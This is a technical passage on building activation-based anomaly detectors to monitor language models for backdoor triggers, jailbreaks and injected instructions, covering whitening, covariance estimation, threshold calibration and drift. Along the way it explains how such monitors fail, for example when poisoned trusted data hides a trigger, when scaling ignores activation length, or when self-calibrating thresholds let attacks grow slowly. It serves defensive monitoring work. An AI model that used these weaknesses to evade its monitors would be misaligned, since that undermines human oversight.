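Ethayarajh (2019) introduced the cosine measure in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, defining anisotropy as the average cosine between the representations of randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations of each token in the vocabulary and measures how far these averages lie from the overall mean. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, the distance is about 0.8 times the length of the mean, which gives a cosine of 0.61 by the formula above. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, it is 0.6 to 0.7 times the length of the mean, which gives about 0.7. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*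 (2026) found similar values in the middle layers of a model that also produces images. The average cosine was about 0.75 between two random text activations and 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation.

A few coordinates can account for most of the average cosine similarity between token representations. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) split the cosine into the contribution of each coordinate and averaged these contributions over 500,000 pairs of tokens. In two late layers of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one coordinate out of 768 contributed at least 99% of the average cosine. In the last layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

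Timkey and van Schijndel point out that a large but constant coordinate would do little damage to a ranking, because it would add nearly the same amount to every cosine. But the coordinates that dominated the cosine also varied a lot. When the top coordinate was removed from XLNet's last layer, cosines computed from the other 767 explained less than 3% of the variation in the original cosines. Setting coordinates to zero one at a time showed that the ones that dominated the cosine were not the ones that mattered most to the model's predictions. Euclidean distance had much the same problem.

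To correct for this, they standardised each coordinate, as in the diagonal version of Mahalanobis distance. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects that the coordinate axes of a language model's activations are arbitrary, so there is no geometric reason to equalise the variance along those axes in particular. Full whitening avoids this objection because it gives the same distances in any coordinate system, but it requires estimating the whole covariance matrix.

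The largest outliers belong to particular tokens. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters and found that the activation of the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text, grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers. They proved that such a token forces one direction to dominate the activations of the whole prompt. When they removed the one contribution that makes the first token's activation so large in Llama 3 8B, that direction no longer dominated.

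This can ruin a detector fitted on all token positions. Suppose one activation in a hundred comes from a first token and is a thousand times as long as the others. The mean is then about ten ordinary lengths from nearly all the activations, and the standard deviation along the first token's direction is about a hundred ordinary lengths. After whitening, an anomaly of ordinary size along that direction is a hundredth of a standard deviation, too small to detect with any threshold. Leaving out the first position solves this. A detector that uses only the final token mostly avoids the problem too, although very large activations also occur on some delimiters, and chat prompts often end with a delimiter.

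Reports about the same model can therefore differ. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum activation of about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two directions explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. For Llama-3-8B, it reports a maximum of only 30 to 40, and explaining the variance takes hundreds of directions at every depth. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large first-token activations in almost every layer of Llama 3 8B. A different choice of tokens could explain this contradiction, and might also be why two directions were enough for Qwen3-8B.

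A direction with high variance also doesn't necessarily hold much information. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to recognise the language of a text. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, a probe restricted to the directions that held 98% of the variance did no better than chance, while a probe using only the remaining directions was right at least 96% of the time. A change of language would therefore barely affect Euclidean distance at those layers. Uneven variance doesn't mean the model is poor, since the two model families with the most extreme measurements were also the best at applying what they had learned in English to other languages.

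### Whitening puts most of the weight on small directions

Whitening counts every direction equally, and in most directions the trusted activations barely vary. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, examined this effect in six encoders, which are models that turn images, and in some cases captions, into vectors. The vectors had 512 or 768 dimensions, but their effective rank $k$ was mostly between 67 and 95, and 205 in one encoder. Whitening reduced the leading $k$ directions' share of the average squared length from 66–69% to 9–27%.

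This drop would occur with any data, because each whitened direction has variance 1, so $k$ directions out of $d$ hold $k/d$ of the total variance. With $k = 95$ and $d = 768$, that is 12%.

Whether the drop helps or harms depends on where the anomalies are. Ahnouch and Elaachak fitted the detector on 2,500 images, either everyday scenes from COCO or small photographs from CIFAR-100, and tested it against images from five other collections. They split $D^2$ into the part from the leading directions and the part from the remaining directions, called the tail. The table gives the AUROCs for two encoders, a version of CLIP trained to match images to captions and DINOv2, trained on images alone.

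| Score | CLIP, COCO | CLIP, CIFAR-100 | DINOv2, COCO | DINOv2, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all directions | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.974 | 0.907 |
| Tail only | 0.896 | 0.949 | 0.973 | 0.916 |
| Leading directions only | 0.414 | 0.801 | 0.167 | 0.212 |
| Nearest-neighbour cosine distance | 0.688 | 0.895 | 0.957 | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis distance after scaling to unit length | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.954 |

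The tail alone does as well as the full score, so the leading directions add nothing to detection here. They still contain information, because an AUROC of 0.167 means that foreign images were usually closer to the trusted mean along them than normal images were. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.833. Ahnouch and Elaachak explain that foreign images have little of the content that the leading directions encode. Mahalanobis distance can't exploit this because it gives high anomaly scores only to large deviations.

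Nearest-neighbour cosine distance scores an image by how far its direction is from those of the most similar trusted images. It doesn't require a covariance matrix or any assumption about the shape of the trusted set. Mahalanobis distance beat it in three of the four settings, by a wide margin for CLIP on COCO, but lost to it for DINOv2 on CIFAR-100.

Other studies also find the signal in low-variance directions. In medical images, *MaRS* (2026) measured the ratio of foreign images' deviations to the normal variance and found it 1.64 times as large in low-variance directions as in high-variance ones. For language models, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the clearest anomalies appear in coordinates that hardly vary on clean inputs. Its detector uses the change in activation from one layer to the next.

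A smaller study shows how easily such results can mislead. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, compared prompts meant to make GPT-2 small go wrong in different ways, for example by using ambiguous words or by asking about things that don't exist. Before whitening, the groups' cosines differed only in the fourth decimal place. After whitening, one measure separated the groups significantly in 90% of runs with 15 prompts per group, but in only 5% of runs with 30. The study also reports clear differences in the last 256 of the 768 directions, which together hold less than 0.1% of the variance, but that result comes from 15 prompts per group and may not hold with more prompts either.

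Errors in the covariance matrix also matter most in the tail. If the estimate of a tiny variance is half the true value, that direction contributes twice as much to $D^2$ as it should for every new input. For this reason, *ReMaD* (2026) recommends dropping the directions with the smallest variance and, when the variance falls off quickly, keeping only enough of the leading ones to hold 99% of the total.

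Such a rule affects models very differently. In the encoders that Ahnouch and Elaachak studied, the tail holds about a third of the variance, so a 99% rule would keep most of the tail's variance. In Qwen3-8B, a 98% rule would keep two directions and discard nearly all the information about language. A defender should check what each part of a language model's spectrum contributes before choosing what percentage of the variance to keep.

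### Why Gaussian thresholds fail

If the trusted activations were Gaussian, $D^2$ would follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, and a defender could look up the threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs. But Ahnouch and Elaachak calculated that, on a larger version of CLIP, such a threshold flags 31% of normal images, and one meant to flag 0.1% flags 26.5%.

The whitened lengths of normal images varied about six times as much as those of Gaussian data with the same covariance. The cause is a scale that the tail directions have in common: some images deviate more than average in the whole tail at once, and others less. Suppose the tail has $m$ directions, and the sum of an image's squared whitened deviations there is a Gaussian sum multiplied by a factor $s$ that differs from image to image, with mean 1 and variance $V$. For a given $s$, the sum has mean $sm$ and variance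 $2ms^2$. Over all images, its variance is $2m(1 + V) + m^2 V$, compared with $2m$ for Gaussian data. The ratio is

$$1 + V\left(1 + \frac{m}{2}\right).$$

The term $m/2$ accounts for most of the excess variance. The larger CLIP model has 673 directions in its tail, so a scale that varies by about 35% from image to image ($V = 0.12$) makes the variance of the sum more than 40 times too large. Ahnouch and Elaachak also fitted a more flexible version of this model, because the scale is not exactly the same throughout the tail.

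The scale explains why earlier checks found nothing wrong. Taken one at a time, the whitened coordinates look almost Gaussian. Previous work tested them in groups of 250 images, and when Ahnouch and Elaachak repeated this, nearly 99% of the tests passed. With all 5,000 images in one group, only 26% passed, compared with 96% for truly Gaussian data. Checking that the average of $D^2$ equals $d$ is also uninformative if the same inputs were used to fit the covariance matrix, because the two are then equal for any data.

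In the earlier calculation for 4,096 dimensions, an extra 5% of variation in normal squared lengths raised the required shift to about 26 standard deviations. An extra 35% would raise it to about 66. Ahnouch and Elaachak tested no language models, so the figure for those could be much lower or higher.

A wrong threshold doesn't affect the ranking of the inputs, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC but an unusable Gaussian threshold. Setting the threshold from the scores of held-out normal inputs brings the false positive rate back to 1%, but it can't make the detector more sensitive. With such a threshold, the DINOv2 detector caught only 61% of the foreign images on COCO, despite an AUROC of 0.974. The false alarms were also uneven. One threshold meant to flag 1% of normal images flagged 3.65% of those that pointed away from the leading direction and none of those aligned with it. In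 a language model, nearly all false alarms could similarly come from a few topics or kinds of user.

### Activations of uneven length

Variation in the length of the original activations causes a separate problem. High-dimensional Gaussian activations would all have lengths close to $\sqrt{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$. But in SwinV2-B, an image classifier that Müller and Hein examined, lengths varied widely within classes, and some classes had much longer activations than others. One shared covariance matrix therefore could not describe all the classes.

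As a result, the Mahalanobis score depended heavily on the activation's length, with long activations scoring high and short ones low whether the image was normal or foreign. Images with little variation, such as a plain black square, tend to produce short activations, so the detector often accepted them as normal. In 17 tests with very simple or random images, which any detector ought to pass, Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 on three different models.

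After Müller and Hein scaled every activation to unit length, the detector passed all 17 tests on each of the three models. In SwinV2-B, the class variances also became more similar, and the distribution along individual directions moved closer to a Gaussian.

One study compared detectors on 44 image models by the share of foreign images each detector accepted when set to accept 95% of normal ones, so lower is better. Scaling activations to unit length reduced the average for Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9%. A nearest-neighbour detector on unit-length activations, which ranks neighbours as cosine similarity does, averaged 48.9% and did worse than the scaled Mahalanobis detector on all 44 models. Both detectors ignore activation length, so the difference suggests that the covariance matrix itself helps. The best earlier detectors of other kinds averaged about 42%.

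Scaling made the results worse on only three models. Two of these were trained with a method that already produces activations of fairly even length, so scaling had little to correct.

Later work found more cases where scaling activations to unit length hurts detection. In Ahnouch and Elaachak's results, it raised DINOv2's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.907 to 0.954 but lowered CLIP's on COCO from 0.895 to 0.853. They conclude that scaling helps when foreign images have different activation lengths from normal ones. Scaling does not remove the common scale in the tail, because that scale is part of an activation's direction, not its length. A detector with unit-length activations therefore still needs a threshold set from data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that scaling clearly worsened several detectors on ImageNet-200, a set of varied photographs,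 but helped on the simpler CIFAR-10. Partial scaling helped on both datasets.

Scaling activations to unit length also gives Mahalanobis distance the main weakness of raw cosine, which is that it ignores length. Point C in the earlier example, at exactly twice the trusted mean, would land on the same point as the mean after scaling. If misbehaviour makes activations longer without changing their direction, the scaled detector will miss it.

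The order of scaling and centring also matters when the shared mean is large. Scaling before centring mostly removes variation along the direction of the mean. Centring before scaling removes the overall size of the deviation, so an input that deviates ten times as far as a normal one in the same direction gets the same score. *MahaVar* (2026) compared the two orders on image models. Centring first made almost no difference for two models with a small mean, but it made detection much worse for ResNet-50, whose mean was about ten times as long. Language models often have a large mean, so a defender should test both orders before relying on either.

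### Why one detector suits some models and fails on others

The same detector, on the same normal and foreign images, can work well with one model and badly with another. Janiak and colleagues tried to predict this from the trusted activations alone. A model's accuracy at its own task was a poor guide, since models whose accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points could be equally good or bad for detection. In some models a few of the highest-variance directions were enough for detection, while in one the best results came mainly from low-variance directions.

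To explain the variation, they write $D^2$ as a size multiplied by a stretch:

$$D^2 = \lVert h - \mu \rVert^2 \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{p_i}{\lambda_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the input's squared deviation that lies along eigenvector $i$. Two normal inputs at the same Euclidean distance can get very different scores if one of them has slightly more of its deviation in directions with a tiny $\lambda_i$. The more the scores of normal inputs vary, the harder it is to pick out an anomaly.

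Janiak and colleagues found that, across models, detection tended to be better when the product $m\lvert s \rvert$ of local dimension and absolute spectral slope was lower. The local dimension $m$ is roughly the number of directions in which an activation's close neighbours are spread, estimated from the distances to the 50 nearest. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of neighbours inside it, which corresponds to a local dimension of 2. The spectral slope $s$ measures how quickly the logarithm of the within-class variances falls from the largest to the smallest. The two measurements can compensate for each other, so neither is enough by itself.

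They also used the product to choose how strongly to scale. Dividing an activation by $\lVert h \rVert^\beta$ leaves it unchanged if $\beta = 0$ and gives it unit length if $\beta = 1$. The best $\beta$ varied widely between models and even between foreign collections. On twelve models, the average share of foreign images accepted was 37.2% without scaling, 36.0% with unit length and 35.3% with a $\beta$ chosen for each model from normal images. Choosing $\beta$ this way improves little on the simple choices on average, and mainly helps avoid bad cases. For one large vision transformer, unit length raised the share from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen $\beta$ kept it at 25.3%.

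The procedure gives a rule for choosing $\beta$ but little explanation of why the rule should work. It picks a value of $\beta$ at which $m\lvert s \rvert$ has a turning point, often a maximum, even though a low product is the good sign when comparing models. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between models need not determine the best $\beta$ within a single model.

Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance from the class distance, which reduces some of the variation between models. Janiak and colleagues found that it beat the plain distance in most settings on one carefully cleaned foreign collection, and that it helped most with models that had no final training on the normal image classes. Across their twelve models and five collections, however, both distances averaged 37.2% (lower is better). Müller and Hein found only a slight average advantage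 for the relative distance, 41.8% against 42.5%, and on three ResNet models it accepted 7 to 13 percentage points more foreign images. When activations were scaled to unit length, the plain distance did better, at 34.9% against 38.9%. Relative distance is therefore worth trying when classes are available, but this scaling seems to solve much of the same problem.

### What to check before trusting a score

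Most of this evidence comes from vision models. Researchers have measured the means and variances of many language models, but the comparisons of tail and leading directions, the 44-model test of scaling, the Gaussian threshold results and the product $m\lvert s \rvert$ all concern images. Language models can have far more concentrated variance and a few enormous activations, and their trusted sets are rarely divided into classes. A photograph from another collection is also a different kind of anomaly from a familiar-looking prompt with a hidden trigger. Defenders can best use the vision results as a list of possible problems to check for in their own model.

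*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures the shared mean in two quick ways, using the average cosine between random pairs of activations and the ratio of the mean activation's length to the average activation length. If all activations had the same length, the average cosine would equal the square of this ratio, so a large difference between the average cosine and the squared ratio is a sign of uneven lengths.

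The other checks need trusted inputs that were not used for fitting, because whitening makes the variance exactly 1 in every direction on the inputs used to compute it. Comparing the tail with the leading directions also requires some bad inputs, or stand-ins such as inputs that trigger a backdoor the defender planted in a copy of the model.

| What to plot | What failure looks like | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
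| Cosines between random pairs of activations | Nearly all are close to 1 | Subtract the mean before using cosine |
| Length of activations by token position | A few positions are hundreds or thousands of times longer | Leave these positions out or fit them separately |
| Eigenvalues from largest to smallest, on a logarithmic scale | One or two directions hold most of the variance | Replace Euclidean distance or centred cosine with a whitened score |
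| Variance of held-out activations in each whitened direction | Far above 1 in the smallest directions | Use more trusted data or shrinkage, or drop the unreliable directions |
| AUROC of the tail and of the leading directions separately | The tail has all the signal | Keep the tail, and don't cut at a fixed share of the variance |
| The same two AUROCs | The leading directions are well below 0.5 | Score them separately and flag unusually small deviations |
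| $D^2$ of held-out trusted inputs beside the chi-squared curve | The scores are spread much more widely than the curve | Set the threshold from the held-out scores |
| $D^2$ against the length of the activation | Scores rise with length, and short activations always pass | Try full and partial scaling, and keep length as a separate warning sign |
| False alarms by topic, language or task | A few groups account for most of them | Give these groups their own means, or their own thresholds |

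## Fitting the detector and setting its threshold

Building a detector starts with collecting trusted inputs, because the covariance matrix and the threshold both depend on them. Later choices, such as which layer to use, can only partly make up for a poor trusted set.

### Choosing trusted inputs that match deployment

The trusted set should resemble the traffic the detector will face in topic, length, format and language. If every trusted prompt is in English, the activations hardly vary along the directions that separate languages, so whitening gives those directions very large weights. If the standard deviation along one of them is 0.1 and a harmless French prompt moves the activation by 2, that shift is 20 standard deviations and adds 400 to $D^2$. In 4,096 dimensions, $D^2$ for normal prompts has a standard deviation of only about 90 if the activations are Gaussian, so the detector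 would flag nearly every French prompt.

LCF, the detector in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, is usually fitted on a trusted set of 200 general instructions. That version did not transfer to an email assistant or to questions about code, so for those uses the researchers fitted LCF on 80 clean examples from the same setting. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, expect that their jailbreak detector would also need recalibrating for specialised fields such as medicine and law.

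The prompts used to fit a detector often differ in length from the ones it later monitors. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and that training on long prompts to get similar results cost more than ten times as much. Fitting an anomaly detector on long prompts is less of a burden, because computing a mean and covariance takes only one pass over the data.

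Length can also make a detector look better than it is. An attack that adds text makes the prompt longer, and the detector may react only to the extra length. To rule this out, the LCF study compared each email or code question with a version containing an injected instruction. Longer additions raised the score less than shorter ones did, so length did not explain the detections. An unfamiliar name can inflate a detector's results in the same way, which is a problem with the "quirky" models that Johnston and colleagues tested.

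A trusted set can also be too broad. If half the trusted prompts were French, the standard deviation along the language direction would rise from 0.1 to about 1. An anomaly that moved the activation by 1 in that direction would then be a shift of about 1 standard deviation instead of 10. Using the class-conditional distance, with one mean per language, keeps the standard deviation at 0.1 without flagging French prompts as anomalous.

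The defender should then split the trusted inputs into three parts, one for fitting, one for setting the threshold and one for testing, keeping near-copies in the same part. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports that 207 of the 969 distinct test requests in a published data set on refusals also appeared in the training data. Splitting by request, user or conversation avoids this overlap.

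### Choosing layers and tokens

No single layer suits every threat. In the LCF tests, the best layer for detecting a backdoor ranged from layer 3 in one model to layer 45 in another. Jailbreak prompts caused their largest deviations mostly in the first few layers, and injected instructions mostly in the middle ones. Choosing the best layer requires examples of the misbehaviour, which the defender may not have.

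LCF therefore uses every layer, in four steps:

1. At the last token of the prompt, it computes the change in activation from each layer to the next.
2. It scores each change with the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which gives one number per layer.
3. It standardises these numbers, because typical scores differ between layers.
4. It treats the 28 to 48 standardised scores as a new vector and computes that vector's Mahalanobis distance from its trusted mean, with a covariance matrix that includes the correlations between layers.

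The last step uses a covariance matrix of at most 48 by 48, which can be estimated from 200 examples. It also flags unusually low layer scores as well as high ones. This could help detect anomalies that lie closer to the trusted mean than normal inputs do, as foreign images did along the leading directions of some encoders.

The researchers compared the all-layer detector with one that used only the third-to-last layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the single-layer detector missed 14.2% of backdoored prompts on average, and the all-layer detector missed 0.9%. On Gemma-2, where the signal was always in the late layers, the single-layer detector did slightly better, missing 0.1% against 0.7%. Using all layers can also dilute a signal. For one backdoor in Llama-3, the single-layer detector missed 0.5% of triggered prompts and the all-layer detector missed 30%. The all-layer detector also flagged slightly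 more normal prompts on all four models. It is the safer choice when the threat is unknown, but adding a separate threshold on the highest single-layer score would reduce the dilution.

The final prompt token is a sensible place to check for a backdoor, but a jailbreak may become visible only in the answer. Liu and colleagues found that activations at the end of a jailbreak prompt often overlapped with those of harmless prompts, then moved towards those of malicious requests as the model wrote its answer. In Llama-2-7B, this took more than 37 tokens on average. They fitted the harmless and malicious regions on instructions rather than answers, because models often refuse malicious requests and so produce no harmful answers to fit on. A detector that uses only normal data can be fitted directly on normal answers.

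Monitoring many tokens requires pooling, or combining their scores into one. Averaging over a whole text can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose 20 of a text's 2,000 tokens are harmful, and each of those 20 has its score raised by the same amount. If scores vary independently from token to token, averaging over just those 20 separates the text from a normal one by ten times as many standard deviations as averaging over all 2,000.

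The defender doesn't know where the 20 tokens are, so the detector has to average over short windows and take the highest result. Taking the highest result also raises the scores of normal texts. With 100 separate windows and Gaussian scores, the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate rises from 2.3 standard deviations to 3.7, which is a small increase compared with the tenfold gain in signal strength.

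Developers have settled on similar designs. One of the Gemini researchers' probes takes the highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's jailbreak monitor, which averages the probe's output over 16 tokens in training and uses a running average in deployment. Without this smoothing, a single odd token could block a harmless answer. The paper also reports that a probe using all layers let through fewer attacks than one using only some of them.

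Liu and colleagues require the smoothed score to stay high for three tokens in a row. They use eight layers, but chose them using jailbreak examples.

### Estimating the covariance matrix

The covariance matrix of $n$ trusted activations has at most $n - 1$ directions with non-zero variance. With 500 samples in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,597 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero, even if the true activations vary there. The matrix then has no inverse, so software often substitutes a pseudoinverse, which ignores the zero-variance directions. An anomaly that lies entirely in those directions adds nothing to the score.

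Having more samples than dimensions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all the true variances are 1 and the defender has 8,192 Gaussian samples, twice the number of dimensions. A standard result in random matrix theory, the Marchenko–Pastur law, gives the range of the estimated variances:

$$\left(1 \pm \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 = \left(1 \pm \sqrt{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 0.09 \ \text{to} \ 2.9.$$

The smallest estimates are too small by a factor of about 11, so the detector gives those directions 11 times the weight they should have. The estimated matrix fits the samples it came from, whose average $D^2$ is exactly 4,096. For a fresh normal input the average is about

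$$d \cdot \frac{n}{n - d} = 2d = 8{,}192.$$

The doubling occurs for any true covariance, because a linear change of coordinates affects neither score. A threshold based on the fitted samples would therefore flag almost every new input. Reducing the excess from 100% to 10% would take about 45,000 samples.

Setting the threshold on fresh data removes these false alarms, but the detector is still moderately less sensitive. With a perfectly known covariance, a shift along one direction must reach 16.5 standard deviations to be detected. This rises to about 19.6 when the covariance is estimated from 8,192 samples and about 30 with 4,500.

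A defender with few samples has several remedies, each of which discards some possible signal.

Ridge regularisation adds a constant $\lambda$ to every variance, replacing $\hat\Sigma$ with $\hat\Sigma + \lambda I$. This makes the matrix invertible and limits the weight of any single direction. Deviations in directions whose true variance is far below $\lambda$ then contribute almost nothing.

Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

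$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\hat\Sigma + \alpha \, \frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{d} \, I.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary covariance estimate, and setting $\alpha = 1$ makes the Mahalanobis distance rank inputs exactly as Euclidean distance does. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage calculates $\alpha$ from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance estimate. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) takes an $\alpha$ of 1 as a sign that the data contain no evidence of correlations worth using.

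Shrinkage can be much stronger than $\alpha$ suggests when variance is very uneven. In Qwen3-8B, two of the 4,096 directions held 98% of the variance, so the average variance over all directions is about 50 times the average over the other 4,094. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 then adds about five times their own average variance to those 4,094 directions, which makes the score there close to plain Euclidean distance. Removing the two dominant directions first and scoring them separately avoids this. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage has a related weakness because it minimises a squared error dominated by errors in the largest variances, while the detector depends on the inverse of the smallest.

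If the defender keeps only the leading $k$ components, the number of samples must be large relative to $k$ rather than $d$. But the score then ignores anomalies in the other directions, which held most of the signal in several image encoders. The defender can recover part of that signal by adding the total squared deviation in the discarded directions as one extra number.

The diagonal version needs few samples, so LCF can use it with 200 examples, but it misses broken correlations. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025) proves that, at the same false alarm rate, the full covariance can detect more when the shift lies in a direction of low variance. In the earlier example with correlation 0.9 and a shift of (1, −1), if the coordinates are Gaussian, the full distance catches over 90% of the shifted inputs at a 1% false alarm rate, while the diagonal version catches about 2%.

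In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2023), Talur, Smirnov and Missault compared three of these remedies on chatbot requests. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional activations, on a few examples of each kind of request and tested how well the distance separated unfamiliar kinds from familiar ones. The table gives the AUROCs.

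| Trusted examples | Uncorrected | Diagonal | Shrinkage, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (ROSTD, broad categories) | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| 25 (SNIPS) | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| 60 (ROSTD, fine categories) | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| 750 (CLINC150) | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| 1,500 (CLINC150) | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.960 |

With 60 examples or fewer, some correction was essential, but results varied less between the three corrections than between repeats of the experiment with different examples. With 1,500, the uncorrected estimate did as well as any. The data sets differ in difficulty, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

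In another test, Talur and colleagues used the same model, trained on 60 examples, but computed the covariance from about 30,000, which raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.99. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, fewer than the number of dimensions, probably because the activations of a model fine-tuned to sort requests vary mainly in a few directions. A general-purpose language model may need far more examples.

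Stronger regularisation isn't always better. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), a study of robots, Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar situations most accurately but tended to overfit its calibration data. Shrinkage and dropping components made it more stable, but also less able to distinguish unfamiliar situations from familiar ones. A defender without anomalous examples can choose the $\alpha$ that makes held-out trusted activations most probable under the fitted Gaussian. This protects against overfitting, but the anomaly may appear in a direction that matters little for describing normal data.

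### When the trusted set contains bad inputs

A few bad inputs in the trusted set can hide all others like them. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the trusted inputs contain a backdoor trigger that shifts the activation by $\delta$ standard deviations along one direction. They pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the variance, so a new triggered input adds only

$$\frac{(1 - \varepsilon)^2 \delta^2}{1 + \varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)\delta^2} < \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

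to $D^2$, on average over the trigger's effect and ignoring ordinary variation. With 5% contamination, this is less than 19 however large the shift. In 4,096 dimensions, raising the score by three of its own standard deviations takes about 270, so even four bad inputs in a thousand are enough to keep the trigger below that level.

Robust estimators are meant to fit only the clean majority. The minimum covariance determinant method searches for the subset of a chosen size, say 75% of the inputs, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the most compact one. The usual algorithm fits a mean and covariance to a small random subset, keeps the 75% of inputs closest to that mean in Mahalanobis distance, then refits and repeats until the subset stops changing. A final correction enlarges the variances, because estimates from a compact subset are too small. SPECTRE also uses robust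 covariance estimates, to filter poisoned training data.

The subset must contain more inputs than there are dimensions, so a defender working with activations usually has to reduce the number of dimensions first, which may remove the direction that the trigger uses. Trimming also tends to drop rare but harmless inputs, such as those in a minority language, and the detector then flags similar inputs when it is deployed. A person should review what the algorithm discards. Talur and colleagues also call shrinkage "robust", meaning that it is stable with few samples, but it does not remove contamination.

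### Setting the threshold from normal data

A chi-squared table gives the wrong threshold because real scores vary far more than Gaussian ones, so the defender should use the scores of normal inputs that played no part in the fitting. Conformal prediction, a statistical framework for comparing new data with a reference sample, gives a rule for doing this. For $m$ calibration scores and a target false alarm rate $\alpha$ (not the shrinkage strength), *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026), a study of particle-physics data, sets the threshold at the

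$$\lceil (m + 1)(1 - \alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest score.}$$

With 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, this is the 991st smallest score, and the detector flags any input that scores higher.

The same comparison can produce a conformal p-value for each new input:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{m + 1}.$$

Flagging inputs with $p \leq \alpha$ limits the chance of a false alarm to $\alpha$ if new normal inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. This guarantee holds for any anomaly score and does not require Gaussian activations, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) explains. However, a poor score detects few anomalies. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses this method to detect questions outside the field of a specialised language model.

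The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration inputs and a 1% target, the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores, and the actual false alarm rate has a 37% chance of being above 1%. Gao's stricter rule requires 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit. This takes at least 59 independent normal cases for a 5% limit, and by the same formula 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. In one of Gao's tests, with an agent operating business software, only 23 such cases were available, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

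The researchers had to fit and calibrate LCF on the same 200 examples. To score each example, they refitted the final covariance matrix on the other 199. They aimed for 10% false alarms but got averages of 12.5% to 15.7% in the backdoor tests and up to 22% in the jailbreak tests. They attribute this to the small sample. Another likely cause is that the means and standard deviations within each layer still came from all 200 examples, which made the left-out example look slightly too normal. A separate calibration set avoids this bias.

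The defender must also calibrate the threshold on the same unit that the alarm applies to, such as a complete task or conversation. False alarms accumulate over the steps of a task, so the threshold should be based on the highest score in each complete task or conversation. Multiple prompts from one user don't count as independent cases.

A carefully calibrated threshold can still fail on new tasks. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain instructions planted by an attacker. The calibration set had 100 normal cases, and the threshold met the stricter rule for a 10% limit on false alarms. On different tasks, the false alarm rate was 18.7% for a probe on the final token and 20% for the probe combined with text features. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have had a probability of about 0.2%.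 Detecting such a mismatch requires measuring the false alarm rate on later normal data, as the physics study did with data recorded weeks apart.

### Drift

Normal traffic changes after calibration. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the possible sources of drift in a deployed system: the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, user feedback and the rules on what it should refuse. When the model is updated, the detector must be completely refitted, because the old mean and covariance describe a different network. Gradual changes are harder to notice. Change-point detection can help by monitoring a statistic over recent inputs, such as the average p-value, and raising an alarm when it moves too far from its reference value.

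*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents a software package for these methods. The package gives more weight to the calibration inputs most similar to current traffic, and it can monitor a stream for drift.

A threshold that adjusts itself to flag a constant share of inputs can miss a gradual increase in attacks. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) warns that a monitor built to tolerate slow harmless change will also tolerate slow harmful change, while its alarm rate stays on target. For example, if the threshold always flags 1% of traffic and attacks slowly grow to 5% of it, four fifths of the attacks get through even if every alarm is correct. It is safer to keep the original detector running for comparison and to add new inputs to the trusted set only after someone has reviewed a sample of them.

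### Ten bad requests in a million

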